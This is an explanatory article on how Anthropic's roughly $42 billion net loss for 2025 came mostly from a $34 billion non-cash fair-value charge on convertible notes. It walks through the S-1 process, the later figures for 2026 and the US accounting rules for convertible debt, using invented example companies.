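# The $34 billion convertible-financing charge in Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025

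## The prospectus and the terms needed to read it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, made a net loss of about $42 billion in 2025. It spent about $8 billion more running the business than it earned. The other $34 billion or so was an accounting entry that involved no cash payment. Investors had put money into Anthropic under agreements that could convert into Anthropic shares. The estimated value of those agreements rose steeply during the year, and Anthropic recorded the rise as a loss.

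These figures became public on 28 September 2026, when Reuters published them after its reporter Echo Wang reviewed a draft of the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A day later, *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, summarised the report and noted that the draft was not public and that Anthropic had declined to comment to Reuters.

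### Anthropic and its prospectus

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The company describes itself as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It must therefore weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. No stock exchange listed its shares until November 2026. Private American companies generally don't have to publish their accounts, which is why a leaked draft was news.

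A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, unless an exemption applies. It usually registers on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the company, its finances and the terms of the sale so that investors can decide whether to buy. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on IPOs describes the usual parts. To understand a loss, a reader mainly needs the financial statements, with their notes and an outside auditor's opinion, and the section in which management explains why results changed from one period to the next. Most companies must supply three years of audited statements. Smaller companies and "emerging growth companies" (broadly, those with revenue under $1.235 billion) may supply two. Anthropic did not tick the box for either category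 on its cover page, so it must supply three.

SEC staff read the filing and send the company comments, concentrating on disclosures that seem to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards. They do not vouch for the filing's accuracy, which remains the responsibility of the company and the others who prepare it. Anthropic's cover page carries a standard warning that it is a crime to tell investors the SEC has approved the prospectus. The SEC's clearance of the IPO is therefore some evidence that the $34 billion entry follows the accounting rules, but not a finding that the amount is correct.

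### From confidential draft to public filing

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. The Reuters report followed on 28 September. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced the public S-1, which still had no number of shares or price range. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, also left the price blank. On 10 November, Anthropic gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share, as ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) reported. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) set the final price at $83 the same day. Trading began on 19 November.

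A confidential draft is a registration statement that SEC staff review out of public view. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), which sets out the agency's current approach, lets any company planning an IPO submit one. The company can then answer the staff's questions, and drop the plan if it likes, before competitors and customers have read its accounts. In return, it must promise to publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the round of presentations at which a company pitches its shares to large investors. Anthropic published its S-1 exactly 15 days before the filing that gave the price range.

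So the secrecy is temporary, and it is also weaker than it sounds. The JOBS Act of 2012 provides confidentiality for drafts, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm among Anthropic's advisers on the IPO, points out that this protection does not cover drafts submitted under the SEC staff's own policy. Anthropic used that policy because it does not count as an emerging growth company. The firm advises companies that do so to request confidential treatment separately.

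Readers can check a public filing, but while a draft is confidential they have only what reporters choose to publish from it. The SEC wants drafts to be substantially complete, but it lets companies leave out financial information that they reasonably expect not to need by the time they file publicly. Companies also revise their drafts, often more than once, in response to SEC staff comments, so the text that Reuters saw in September may not have been the text that Anthropic submitted in June.

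An unfiled version of the prospectus can be unreliable. According to Reuters, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a post on the small AI news blog Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a version of the paperwork on 9 November with about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80. The bankers then learned from a second email that the pricing figures were wrong. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 in the filing the next day.

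The public S-1 is not final either. Its cover carries the warning that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed", and the final prospectus appears only after the SEC has declared the registration effective. Share counts and prices change up to the last evening, but the loss for a year that closed ten months earlier should not change unless the SEC staff or the auditors object to the accounting behind it. Outsiders will eventually be able to see whether the staff objected, because the SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that this happens no earlier than 20 business days after the effective date, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

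### How an income statement runs

An income statement starts with what a company earned over a period and subtracts one kind of cost after another until it reaches the final profit or loss. Take an invented company, Pellam, which sells scheduling software to dentists. Its year looks like this:

| Line | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Servers | −4.0 |
| Staff | −6.5 |
| Rent and marketing | −1.5 |
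| **Operating loss** | **−2.0** |
| Interest earned on cash in the bank | +0.3 |
| Interest on a bank loan | −0.2 |
| Fair-value charge on a convertible note | −6.0 |
| Loss before tax | −7.9 |
| Tax | −0.1 |
| **Net loss** | **−8.0** |

Revenue is what customers owe Pellam for the year's service. Subtracting the costs of running the business gives the operating loss of $2 million, which shows whether selling software to dentists is profitable. The items below it mostly concern how Pellam funds itself. Pellam earns a little interest, pays a little, and records a large charge on a note it sold to an investor. The net loss comes after tax and is the "bottom line" that headlines usually quote.

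Pellam's $8 million net loss is four times its operating loss, and almost all of the difference comes from a single row. Pellam spends $12 million for every $10 million of revenue, but someone who saw only the net loss might conclude that it spends nearly twice what it earns. The gap is wider in Anthropic's 2025 statement, where the net loss was about five times the operating loss.

### The terms behind the large row

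A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares of the borrower on agreed terms instead of being repaid in cash. Suppose an investor lends Pellam $4 million, and the note converts at no more than $4 a share the next time Pellam sells stock. The investor will then receive at least a million shares.

*Preferred stock* has priority over common stock, the ordinary shares that founders and employees usually hold. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock. If a buyer pays $5 million for a company in which preferred holders invested $3 million, those holders typically get their $3 million back first, and the common holders divide the rest. Amazon holds non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Amazon attributing most of a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter to that stock.

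*Fair value* is the estimated price at which an asset or a liability would change hands on a given date. If investors are ready to pay $10 a share for Pellam at the end of the year, the note, which carries the right to a million shares, is worth about $10 million. Pellam received $4 million for it. Accounting rules require companies to restate some notes like this one at their current fair value whenever they report, and the $6 million increase is the fair-value charge in the table. A careful valuer would subtract something from the $10 million because the new investors might back out. A listed company can at least look up its share price, but Anthropic's shares had no public market before 19 November 2026, so every earlier fair value rested on an estimate of what they were worth.

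A *non-cash* item is one that a company records in its accounts without making any payment in the period. Pellam's $6 million charge is non-cash because it leaves the company's bank balance unchanged. In a much larger example, Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, while the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Operating losses can also include non-cash items, such as the cost of paying employees in shares. An operating loss is therefore not an exact measure of cash spent, though it is usually closer than a net loss that includes a large fair-value charge.

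*Dilution* is the fall in existing shareholders' percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. A founder with one million of Pellam's five million shares owns 20 percent. Once the note converts, there are six million shares, and the founder's one million are 16.7 percent of the company.

The IPO diluted Anthropic's own holders in the same way. At the closing on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 1.10 billion new Class A shares to the public and another 313 million non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Bot Mutiny took from the filing of 10 November an expected total of about 13.1 billion shares after the offering. Allowing for the larger sale that followed, someone who owned 1 percent of Anthropic before the IPO owned roughly 0.9 percent after it. A further 23.6 million shares in the offering came from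 existing stockholders. Those diluted nobody, because they only changed hands. (A prospectus also has a section headed "Dilution", and there the word has a related but different sense: it compares the IPO price with the book value of each share and with what earlier investors paid.)

### Why a growing company borrows through convertible notes

To sell shares, a company and its investors have to agree on what the company is worth. This is difficult when revenue doubles every few months, because the founders want a price based on next year's sales, the investors want one based on current sales, and a price that seemed fair in March looks too low by June. A convertible note lets them delay that decision. The investor provides the money now, and the price is set when the next group of investors buys shares.

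An investor who agrees to wait takes a risk early, and a common reward for that is a discount. Suppose Pellam's note let the investor convert at 20 percent below the price that new investors pay, with no other terms. If new investors paid $10 a share, the investor would convert $4 million at $8 and get 500,000 shares worth $5 million. If they paid $3, the investor would convert at $2.40 and get about 1.67 million shares, again worth $5 million. A discount by itself gives the investor the same $1 million gain whether new investors pay a high price or a low one.

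An investor who wants to share in the growth also asks for a cap, which is a maximum conversion price. In Pellam's note, the cap is $4. If new investors pay $10 a share, the capped note converts into a million shares worth $10 million, and if they pay $20, the shares are worth $20 million. The cap brings back part of the argument that the note was meant to avoid, because the two sides have to agree on the highest valuation they will apply to the investor's money. That is usually easier than agreeing on the valuation itself. If Pellam fails before it sells any more stock, the investor still holds a loan and has a claim on whatever is left ahead of the shareholders.

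Convertible notes appeal to a company because they raise cash quickly without immediately diluting shareholders. The company can still sell shares at an agreed price at other times, as Anthropic did in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation (one that includes the new money) of $965 billion.

The drawback of a capped note, or one with a fixed conversion price, is that each rise in the share price raises the value of what the company owes the investor, and under fair-value accounting the company books the increase as a loss. At $10 a share, Pellam's note has cost it $6 million on paper. At $20 the loss would be $16 million, even though the company would be doing better by any ordinary standard. If the shares then fell back to $10, Pellam would record a gain of $10 million in what was presumably a bad year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026)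 puts the word "loss" in quotation marks when discussing Anthropic's huge loss for the first half of 2026, and attributes it to the rising stock, which forced the company to revalue its notes.

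## Getting from the operating loss to the net loss

A few published figures are enough to reconstruct Anthropic's 2025 loss. Most come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which first described the draft prospectus. Dina gives a more exact operating loss of $8.06 billion. The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies.

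| 2025 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.585 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −7.33 |
| All other operating expenses | −5.32 |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.06** |
| Fair-value charge | about −34 |
| Interest, tax and anything else | small on balance |
| **Net loss** | **about −42** |

Compute and infrastructure means mainly the chips and data centres on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. This cost was three times as high as in 2024 and exceeded revenue by 60 percent. The row below it is Reuters' $12.65 billion total for operating expenses minus compute, and includes costs such as salaries.

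In the upper part of the table, revenue of $4.585 billion minus expenses of $12.65 billion gives a loss of $8.065 billion, $5 million more than the published $8.06 billion. Reuters gave the expenses to the nearest $10 million, so rounding accounts for the difference.

The figures below the operating loss are much rougher. Adding a $34 billion charge to the $8.06 billion operating loss gives $42.06 billion, but Reuters put the charge at "roughly" $34 billion and the net loss at "near" $42 billion. If both are correct to the nearest billion, the charge was between $33.5 billion and $34.5 billion, and the net loss was between $41.5 billion and $42.5 billion. Subtracting the operating loss and the charge from the net loss then leaves a net total for all other items of between about $1.1 billion of income and $0.9 billion of expense. The published figures are not precise enough to narrow that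 range.

Other items can largely offset each other and leave only a small balance. In the accounts of Pellam, the invented software company, the two interest rows and the tax row cancel out, so subtracting its operating loss from its net loss gives exactly the charge, with no sign of those rows. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Reuters, and must have earned some interest, but costs of a similar size may have offset that income.

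### Do the draft and the public filing agree?

The published figures for 2025 agree where they can be compared. Reuters reported revenue of nearly $4.6 billion based on the draft, and Sacra reported $4.585 billion based on the public filing.

The draft's compute bill also passes a test, though a less direct one. Anthropic publishes a "compute efficiency" ratio, which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025. Sacra gives revenue of $2.545 billion and compute expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year. If the draft's full-year compute figure of $7.33 billion is right, the last quarter had revenue of $2.04 billion and compute expense of $2.95 billion. Dividing one by the other gives 0.69. (Tully also writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents per dollar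 of compute that quarter, which fits neither the ratio nor the draft and looks like a slip.)

A second leak allows a test on a different period, the first half of 2026. On 21 October, five days before the public filing, Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that period, citing a draft prospectus. The figure in the public S-1 is $80.748 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

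Forward-looking figures did change. Dina, following Reuters, put Anthropic's spending commitment to Google at $111.1 billion, while Rijo reported $114.5 billion in the S-1 and $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. Anthropic kept signing contracts through the autumn, which could change its future commitments but not its 2025 sales or costs.

None of these tests covers the 2025 charge itself. Anyone who needs a more exact figure than "roughly $34 billion" will have to consult the audited 2025 income statement in the public filing, preferably in its latest version. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day before the SEC declared the registration effective.

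### The same subtraction for other periods

The 2026 calculation is far more precise because Sacra and Rijo give most figures to the nearest million dollars. In the table below, amounts are in billions of dollars, and the remainder is the net loss minus the operating loss and the fair-value charge.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Fair-value charge | Remainder | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
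| 2024 | about 0.4 | 2.98 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 4.585 | 8.06 | about 34 | between −1.1 and 0.9 | about 42 |
| January–June 2026 | 16.286 | 0.693 | 72.4 | 7.7 | 80.748 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.956 | 0.567 | 21.936 | 0.8 | 23.291 |
| January–September 2026 | 33.242 | 1.260 | 94.324 | 8.5 | 104.039 |

The row for 2024 is incomplete because Dina gives an operating loss for that year but no charge or net loss. The 2024 revenue figure follows from Reuters' statement that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025.

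In the 2026 rows, the half-year and third-quarter figures for revenue, operating loss and net loss add up to the nine-month totals, to the million. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter charge from its nine-month charge leaves $72.388 billion for the half-year, which rounds to the $72.4 billion that Nolan reported from the original S-1. This agreement shows that the reporters copied the numbers correctly and used the same definitions. It is not evidence that the fair values behind the charge were well estimated, and Rijo notes that the nine-month statements are unaudited.

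### The remaining $8.5 billion

As far as the rounded figures show, the operating loss and the charge account for all of Anthropic's net loss in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the net loss was $8.455 billion larger than the two combined, a gap bigger than the operating loss for all of 2025. The operating loss was $1.260 billion and the charge was $94.324 billion, for a total of $95.584 billion, while the net loss was $104.039 billion.

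Sacra reports the three totals but doesn't itemise the remaining difference between them, and neither Nolan nor Tully identifies it. The figures do rule out some explanations, or at least make them less likely.

The charge already includes changes in the value of derivative liabilities (obligations whose value depends mainly on Anthropic's share value) and other financing instruments, so these do not explain the rest of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss. Nolan describes the $72.4 billion charge for the half-year as reflecting the increased value of convertible notes, but Sacra gives the same figure for convertible notes, derivative liabilities and other financing instruments together.

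The operating loss already includes the cost of employee shares and donations, so they don't explain the larger net loss either. Anthropic leaves both out when it calculates its "adjusted" profit, but they are still operating expenses.

Income tax is unlikely to account for much of the remainder, since a company with an operating loss usually owes little tax. Ordinary interest also looks too small. About $7.7 billion of the remainder arose in the first half of the year. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, Anthropic would have needed over $150 billion of debt to incur that much interest in six months. Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic has ever raised at $141 billion, much of it from selling shares, which carry no interest. Interest expense remains a possible explanation, though, because in the accounts it can also include the gradual write-up of a note first recorded below its repayment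 amount. That write-up involves no payment and can be large.

Losses on issuing or settling financing instruments are a better fit. Suppose Pellam sells a second note for $4 million, but generous conversion terms make the note worth $5 million on the day of the sale. Pellam has taken on a $5 million liability for $4 million of cash, and it may have to record a $1 million loss immediately. It would also lose $1 million if it settled a note carried at $10 million with shares worth $11 million. Companies often report such losses on separate lines from later changes in fair value.

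The timing is also circumstantial evidence for this. Anthropic raised $95 billion in two funding rounds in the first half of 2026, when the remainder was $7.7 billion. Sacra lists no new round in the third quarter, when the remainder was $0.8 billion. However, other costs could have followed the same pattern.

The gross costs must be larger than $8.5 billion, because interest income offsets part of them. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after its May funding round, according to Tully. At an assumed return of 4 percent a year, that would earn about $1.2 billion a quarter. The third quarter's remainder of $0.8 billion would then be about $2 billion of costs minus that interest.

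Most of the remainder probably wasn't paid in cash either, but the exact share is uncertain. American accounting rules normally count interest and tax payments against the cash a company gets from its operations, and Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion over the nine months. That result would be surprising after $8 billion of interest and tax payments. Still, published sources describe only the $94.3 billion as non-cash, so calling the whole gap between the operating loss and the net loss "non-cash" involves a guess about the last $8.5 billion.

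The amended S-1 should show what accounts for the difference between the operating loss and the net loss, both in the income statement rows between the two figures and in the notes on Anthropic's financing.

### A smaller operating loss and a larger net loss

Anthropic's operating loss fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its net loss rose from about $42 billion to $104 billion.

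The operating loss fell because revenue grew faster than costs. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.76 for every dollar of revenue. Rijo's and Sacra's quarterly figures imply that it spent $1.35 per dollar in the first quarter of 2026 and 92 cents in the second, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it spent $1.03 per dollar and made an operating loss again. Costs did not fall over this period. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure alone in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $7.33 billion in all of 2025.

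The net loss grew because Anthropic's shares became more valuable, which increased the fair-value charge. Investors were willing to pay more for the shares partly because the company's sales were growing so fast.

Anthropic's net loss can be smaller even when its business is doing worse, as happened in the third quarter. Its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. But its net loss was $23.3 billion, well below the average of $40.4 billion per quarter for the previous two quarters, because the fair-value charge had shrunk.

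Two accurate headlines about the same filing can therefore seem to disagree. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) refers to the operating result, which had just turned from profit to loss, while ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) refers to the net loss.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter operating loss, which Rijo quotes from the amendment. It used $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its programme of matching donations. The operating loss is a steadier measure than the net loss, but it still includes these donation charges, which have little to do with selling AI models. Without them, Anthropic would have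 made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The downward trend in the operating loss may not continue into 2027. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that it expects its costs to increase and its losses to continue. Sacra puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September 2026. Some of that money may go on equipment, whose cost enters the income statement over several years, but the total is still large compared with the company's operating expenses of $34.5 billion in the nine months through September 2026. Whether the operating loss stays small depends on revenue growing about as fast as computing costs.

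### Common misreadings

Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025 was much larger than its spending. Its operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, and customers' payments covered a good part of them. Its net losses for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about $146 billion, more than the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says it has raised in its whole history. If those losses had been spending, the money would be gone, but Mowshowitz counts $131 billion still on hand.

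The charge can be only part of the difference between the operating loss and the net loss. For 2025, subtracting the operating loss of about $8 billion from the net loss of about $42 billion gives the charge to within rounding. The same subtraction for the first half of 2026 gives $80.1 billion, which overstates the charge by $7.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes that half-year's net loss to the revaluing of the notes, which accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Reuters was more careful and said the loss was due "in large part" to the notes, and Tully wrote of the "vast bulk". The remaining tenth, which includes the operating loss, is over $8 billion.

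Comparing periods of different lengths is also misleading. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion is slightly less than twice its $42 billion loss for 2025, but it accumulated in half the time. It is fairer to compare the same months of each year, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik does in *Anthropic's Net Loss Quadruples to $104Bln in January-September Period* (2026). "Quadruples" implies a net loss of roughly $26 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

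Comparing a full year with a half-year overstates how much Anthropic's operating loss shrank. The loss was $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of 91 percent. Nolan compares the half-year with the first half of 2025, when the operating loss was $2.1 billion, which gives a drop of 67 percent. The first percentage is higher because about $6 billion of the 2025 loss came in the second half of the year.

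Doubling a half-year figure does not give a reliable full-year estimate. Twice the operating loss for the first half of 2025 is $4.2 billion, about half the actual full-year operating loss. The fair-value charge is even less likely to be similar from one half to the next, because it depends on how much the estimated share value changes between reporting dates. It averaged $36.2 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, then fell to $21.9 billion in the third quarter.

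## How a higher valuation becomes a charge against earnings

A rise in a company's share value normally doesn't affect its income statement, because companies don't record profits or losses on their own shares. It leads to a charge only when an investor holds a claim that counts as a liability and the company carries that liability at fair value. American accounting rules use a series of tests to determine whether both conditions are met, and the same note can produce a charge of billions of dollars or no charge at all depending on the results.

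The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes these rules and publishes them in numbered topics as the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). *Accounting for debt and equity instruments in financing transactions*, a guide from the large accounting firm RSM, follows the usual order, starting with ASC 480, which separates liabilities from equity, and then turning to the tests for derivatives.

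### Liability or equity: ASC 480

A liability is something a company owes. Equity is what remains for the owners after the company has met its liabilities. Net income can include changes in the value of a liability, but not changes in the value of equity.

ASC 480 deals mainly with instruments that look like equity but work like debt. Shares that a company must buy back on a set date are liabilities, and so is a promise to buy its own shares for cash. ASC 480 also covers some promises to deliver a varying number of shares, such as $1 million worth of stock at the price on the delivery date. The recipient gains nothing if the share price rises before then, so in economic terms the company owes a sum of money and pays it in stock.

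A convertible note is a loan, so it is a liability until it converts. If the note will deliver shares worth a fixed dollar amount, ASC 480 may also require the company to treat it as debt payable in stock.

### Splitting off a derivative: ASC 815-15

A convertible note combines an ordinary loan with a right to acquire shares. If the company sold that right separately, it would be an option on the company's stock, and companies generally have to carry such options at fair value. Deloitte's *Chapter 4 — Traditional Convertible Debt* explains that FASB did not want companies to avoid this treatment by putting the option inside another contract. ASC 815-15 therefore specifies when companies must separate such a feature, called an "embedded derivative", from the loan.

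Under Deloitte's *Appendix A — Embedded Derivative Analysis*, a company that already remeasures the whole note at fair value through earnings does not separate the conversion feature. Otherwise, the company must separate it if the feature's risks are not closely related to the loan's and the feature would count as a derivative on its own. The first condition is easy to meet, because a loan's value depends on interest rates and the borrower's credit, while a conversion right's value depends on the share price.

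The second condition, which decides most cases, is that the derivative can be settled in cash or in something the holder can readily turn into cash. Shares in an unlisted company usually fail that test, so a private company often doesn't have to account for the conversion feature separately. Deloitte's *6.2 Conversion, Exchange, and Indexed Features in Debt Hosts* says the company has to keep checking, because a market for the shares may develop later, as it does in an IPO.

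There is also an exception for contracts on a company's own stock. A conversion feature qualifies if its value depends on the company's share price in a suitably simple way, such as a fixed number of shares for a fixed amount of debt, and the company can settle in shares. In the example in Deloitte's *12.4 Convertible Debt With a Bifurcated Embedded Conversion Feature*, the holder lends $1,000 and may convert it into 100 shares, but certain events outside the company's control would force the company to settle in cash. The conversion right therefore fails the second condition, and the company has to carry it as a derivative liability.

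A similar analysis applies to redemption features. Startup notes often entitle the lender to more than the original loan if someone buys the company, and the borrower may have to account for that right separately from the note even if it doesn't have to separate the conversion feature.

When a company splits a note, it first works out the fair value of the derivative and assigns the rest of the money it received to the loan. Deloitte's *8.5 Accounting for Embedded Derivatives* states that a company that must separate several features combines them into one derivative, and that an option usually has some value from the first day. The loan therefore starts below its repayment amount, and the company records the difference as interest expense over time.

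### Carrying the whole note at fair value: ASC 825-10

A company can avoid the split by choosing to carry the entire note at fair value. It normally makes this choice, called the "fair value option", when it issues the note, and cannot reverse it. One reason to choose it is to avoid analyzing the note's conversion features. Deloitte's *Convertible Debt (Before Adoption of ASU 2020-06)* describes that analysis as potentially "time-consuming and complex", and the company would have to keep revisiting it.

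A company cannot use the fair value option for a note that has a separate equity component. This generally excludes notes for which investors pay substantially more than face value, because the company records the premium in equity. A staff memo for the EITF (2023), the Emerging Issues Task Force that advises FASB, confirms that the latest reform of the rules kept this treatment of premiums.

Anthropic appears to have used the fair value option. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the final prospectus, reports that the company carries its convertible notes as a liability at fair value and charges increases in that value to its results. A CNBC passage in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) attributes most of the nine-month loss to the "change in fair value of convertible notes and derivative liabilities". If Anthropic had split the notes into loans and derivatives, it would have remeasured only the derivatives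 at fair value and recorded increases in the loans' carrying amount as interest expense. A change in the fair value of the notes themselves suggests that it remeasures them whole, although neither description names the fair value option. The mention of derivative liabilities suggests that the ASC 815 rules also apply to some of its obligations.

The terms of the notes determine how much Anthropic's choice of fair value added to the $34 billion charge. If the conversion features otherwise had to be accounted for separately from the notes, Anthropic would have recorded most of the same loss on the resulting derivatives. If the features qualified for an exception, most of the charge would not exist without that choice.

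### Notes that stay at cost: ASC 470-20

If a note does not need to be split and the company has not chosen fair value, ASC 470-20 usually applies. The company records a single liability at roughly the amount it borrowed. It then recognizes interest, and any difference between that amount and the eventual repayment, in the income statement over the life of the loan, regardless of the share price.

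Companies once had to record part of certain convertible notes as equity, for example when the conversion price was below the share price on the day of issue. FASB abolished two of these methods in 2020 through ASU 2020-06, so companies now split fewer notes between debt and equity.

### A $1 billion note, step by step

Suppose an invented company, Tarnwell, is worth $60 billion and borrows $1 billion through a convertible note. The note pays no interest and falls due in five years. It converts into 100 million shares, one-sixtieth of the 6 billion outstanding after conversion. Each share is worth $10, so the note's shares are worth $1 billion, the amount the investor paid. Tarnwell chooses to carry the whole note at fair value.

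By the end of the year, Tarnwell is worth $180 billion, or $30 a share. The investor's 100 million shares are worth $3 billion, and the note then converts.

Accountants record each event as a debit and an equal credit. A debit increases an asset or an expense, or reduces a liability. A credit increases a liability, equity or income.

| Event | Debit | Credit | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
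| Tarnwell issues the note | Cash | Convertible note | 1,000 |
| Tarnwell's value rises to $180 billion | Fair-value charge | Convertible note | 2,000 |
| The note converts | Convertible note | Common stock and paid-in capital | 3,000 |

Only the first entry involves cash. The second reduces Tarnwell's net income by $2 billion, because the debt it had recorded at $1 billion is now worth $3 billion. The third removes the debt and records the new shares at the same value. Tarnwell has already recorded the whole increase, so the conversion produces no further gain or loss.

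The effect on the balance sheet, leaving out the rest of Tarnwell's business, looks like this:

| $ million | After issue | At $180 billion | After conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Convertible note | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Paid-in capital | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Accumulated loss | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| **Total equity** | **0** | **−2,000** | **1,000** |

Before conversion, the charge reduces Tarnwell's reported equity by $2 billion. Conversion then adds $3 billion, leaving equity $1 billion above its starting point, which is the amount of cash the investor put in. The accumulated loss stays in the accounts, but the larger paid-in capital offsets it.

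The other accounting routes lead to the same total equity after conversion, with different losses along the way. To split the note, Tarnwell needs a value for the loan without the conversion right. Assume that this is $750 million at issue, so the conversion right is worth $250 million, and that interest rates and Tarnwell's credit don't change. The results for the first year, before conversion, are:

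| $ million | Liability at year-end | Fair-value charge | Interest expense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole note at fair value | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Conversion right split off | 3,000 | 1,956 | 44 |
| Single liability at cost | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the note affects how the $2 billion is classified more than it affects the total, with $44 million recorded as interest. Leaving the note at cost removes the loss, even though the investor still receives $3 billion of shares.

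The example treats all of Tarnwell's shares as equally valuable, ignores tax, and assumes that the note is worth exactly as much as the shares it converts into. A real noteholder also has a right to repayment, which adds value, and may have to wait before converting or selling, which reduces it.

The example also assumes that Tarnwell raised no new money as its value tripled. Suppose instead that the $180 billion is a post-money valuation that includes $30 billion from new investors. The existing 6 billion shares, including those the note would convert into, are then worth $150 billion, or $25 each. The note is worth $2.5 billion, and the charge is $1.5 billion. Multiplying a company's headline valuation by an old ownership percentage can therefore overstate the charge.

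### What conversion and falling values do

After conversion, the investor holds ordinary equity, which Tarnwell doesn't remeasure. If the shares later double to $60, Tarnwell records no charge. But the last remeasurement takes place at conversion, so a jump in the share price just beforehand still adds to the charge. If the shares had reached $35 by then, Tarnwell would have recorded another $500 million in charges.

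Charges can also stop without a conversion if the company has split the note. If a conversion right no longer meets the conditions for separation, perhaps because the terms that could force cash settlement have expired, the company moves it into equity, as Deloitte explains in its chapter on traditional convertible debt. A company that has chosen fair value for the whole note can't do this.

An IPO ends the charges only for notes that convert. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's notes carried rights to 1.84 billion shares, of which 293 million were due to be issued at the offering. The notes covering the rest, about 84 percent, became "rollover notes" that remain a liability on Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic must now value them against a listed share price each quarter. Because they cover about 1.55 billion shares, every $1 rise in that price adds roughly $1.5 billion to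 its reported loss, and every $1 fall reduces the loss by the same amount.

A fall in the company's value produces a gain. If Tarnwell's note had not converted and Tarnwell's value had dropped from $180 billion to $120 billion in the following year, the shares the note converts into would have been worth $2 billion. Tarnwell would have reduced the note liability by $1 billion and recorded a gain of the same amount in net income. The net charge over the two years would have been $1 billion.

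Tarnwell's gains when its valuation falls are limited, while a rising valuation can increase its charges without limit. If the company were worth $30 billion, the shares from converting the note would be worth only $500 million, but the holder could wait for Tarnwell to repay $1 billion. As long as investors expect repayment, the note will be worth much more than those shares.

### Why the conversion terms matter

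Now suppose that Tarnwell's note converts into $1 billion worth of shares at the price of the next funding round, whatever that price is. The holder gets 100 million shares at $10 if the round values the company at $60 billion, or 33.3 million shares at $30 if it values the company at $180 billion.

| Company's value at the next round | 100 million shares | $1 billion of shares | $1 billion converted at a 20 percent discount |
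| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $180 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $360 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |

When the dollar amount is fixed, Tarnwell's success has almost no effect on what it owes. The fair value can move a little as interest rates change or as the next round becomes more likely. With a 20 percent discount, it can rise towards $1.25 billion as the round approaches, but no higher.

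The older rules in Deloitte's *Chapter 7 — Beneficial Conversion Features* cover this type of arrangement, in which the conversion terms continuously reset "so as to provide a fixed value" of stock. The holder is in much the same position as a lender who expects cash.

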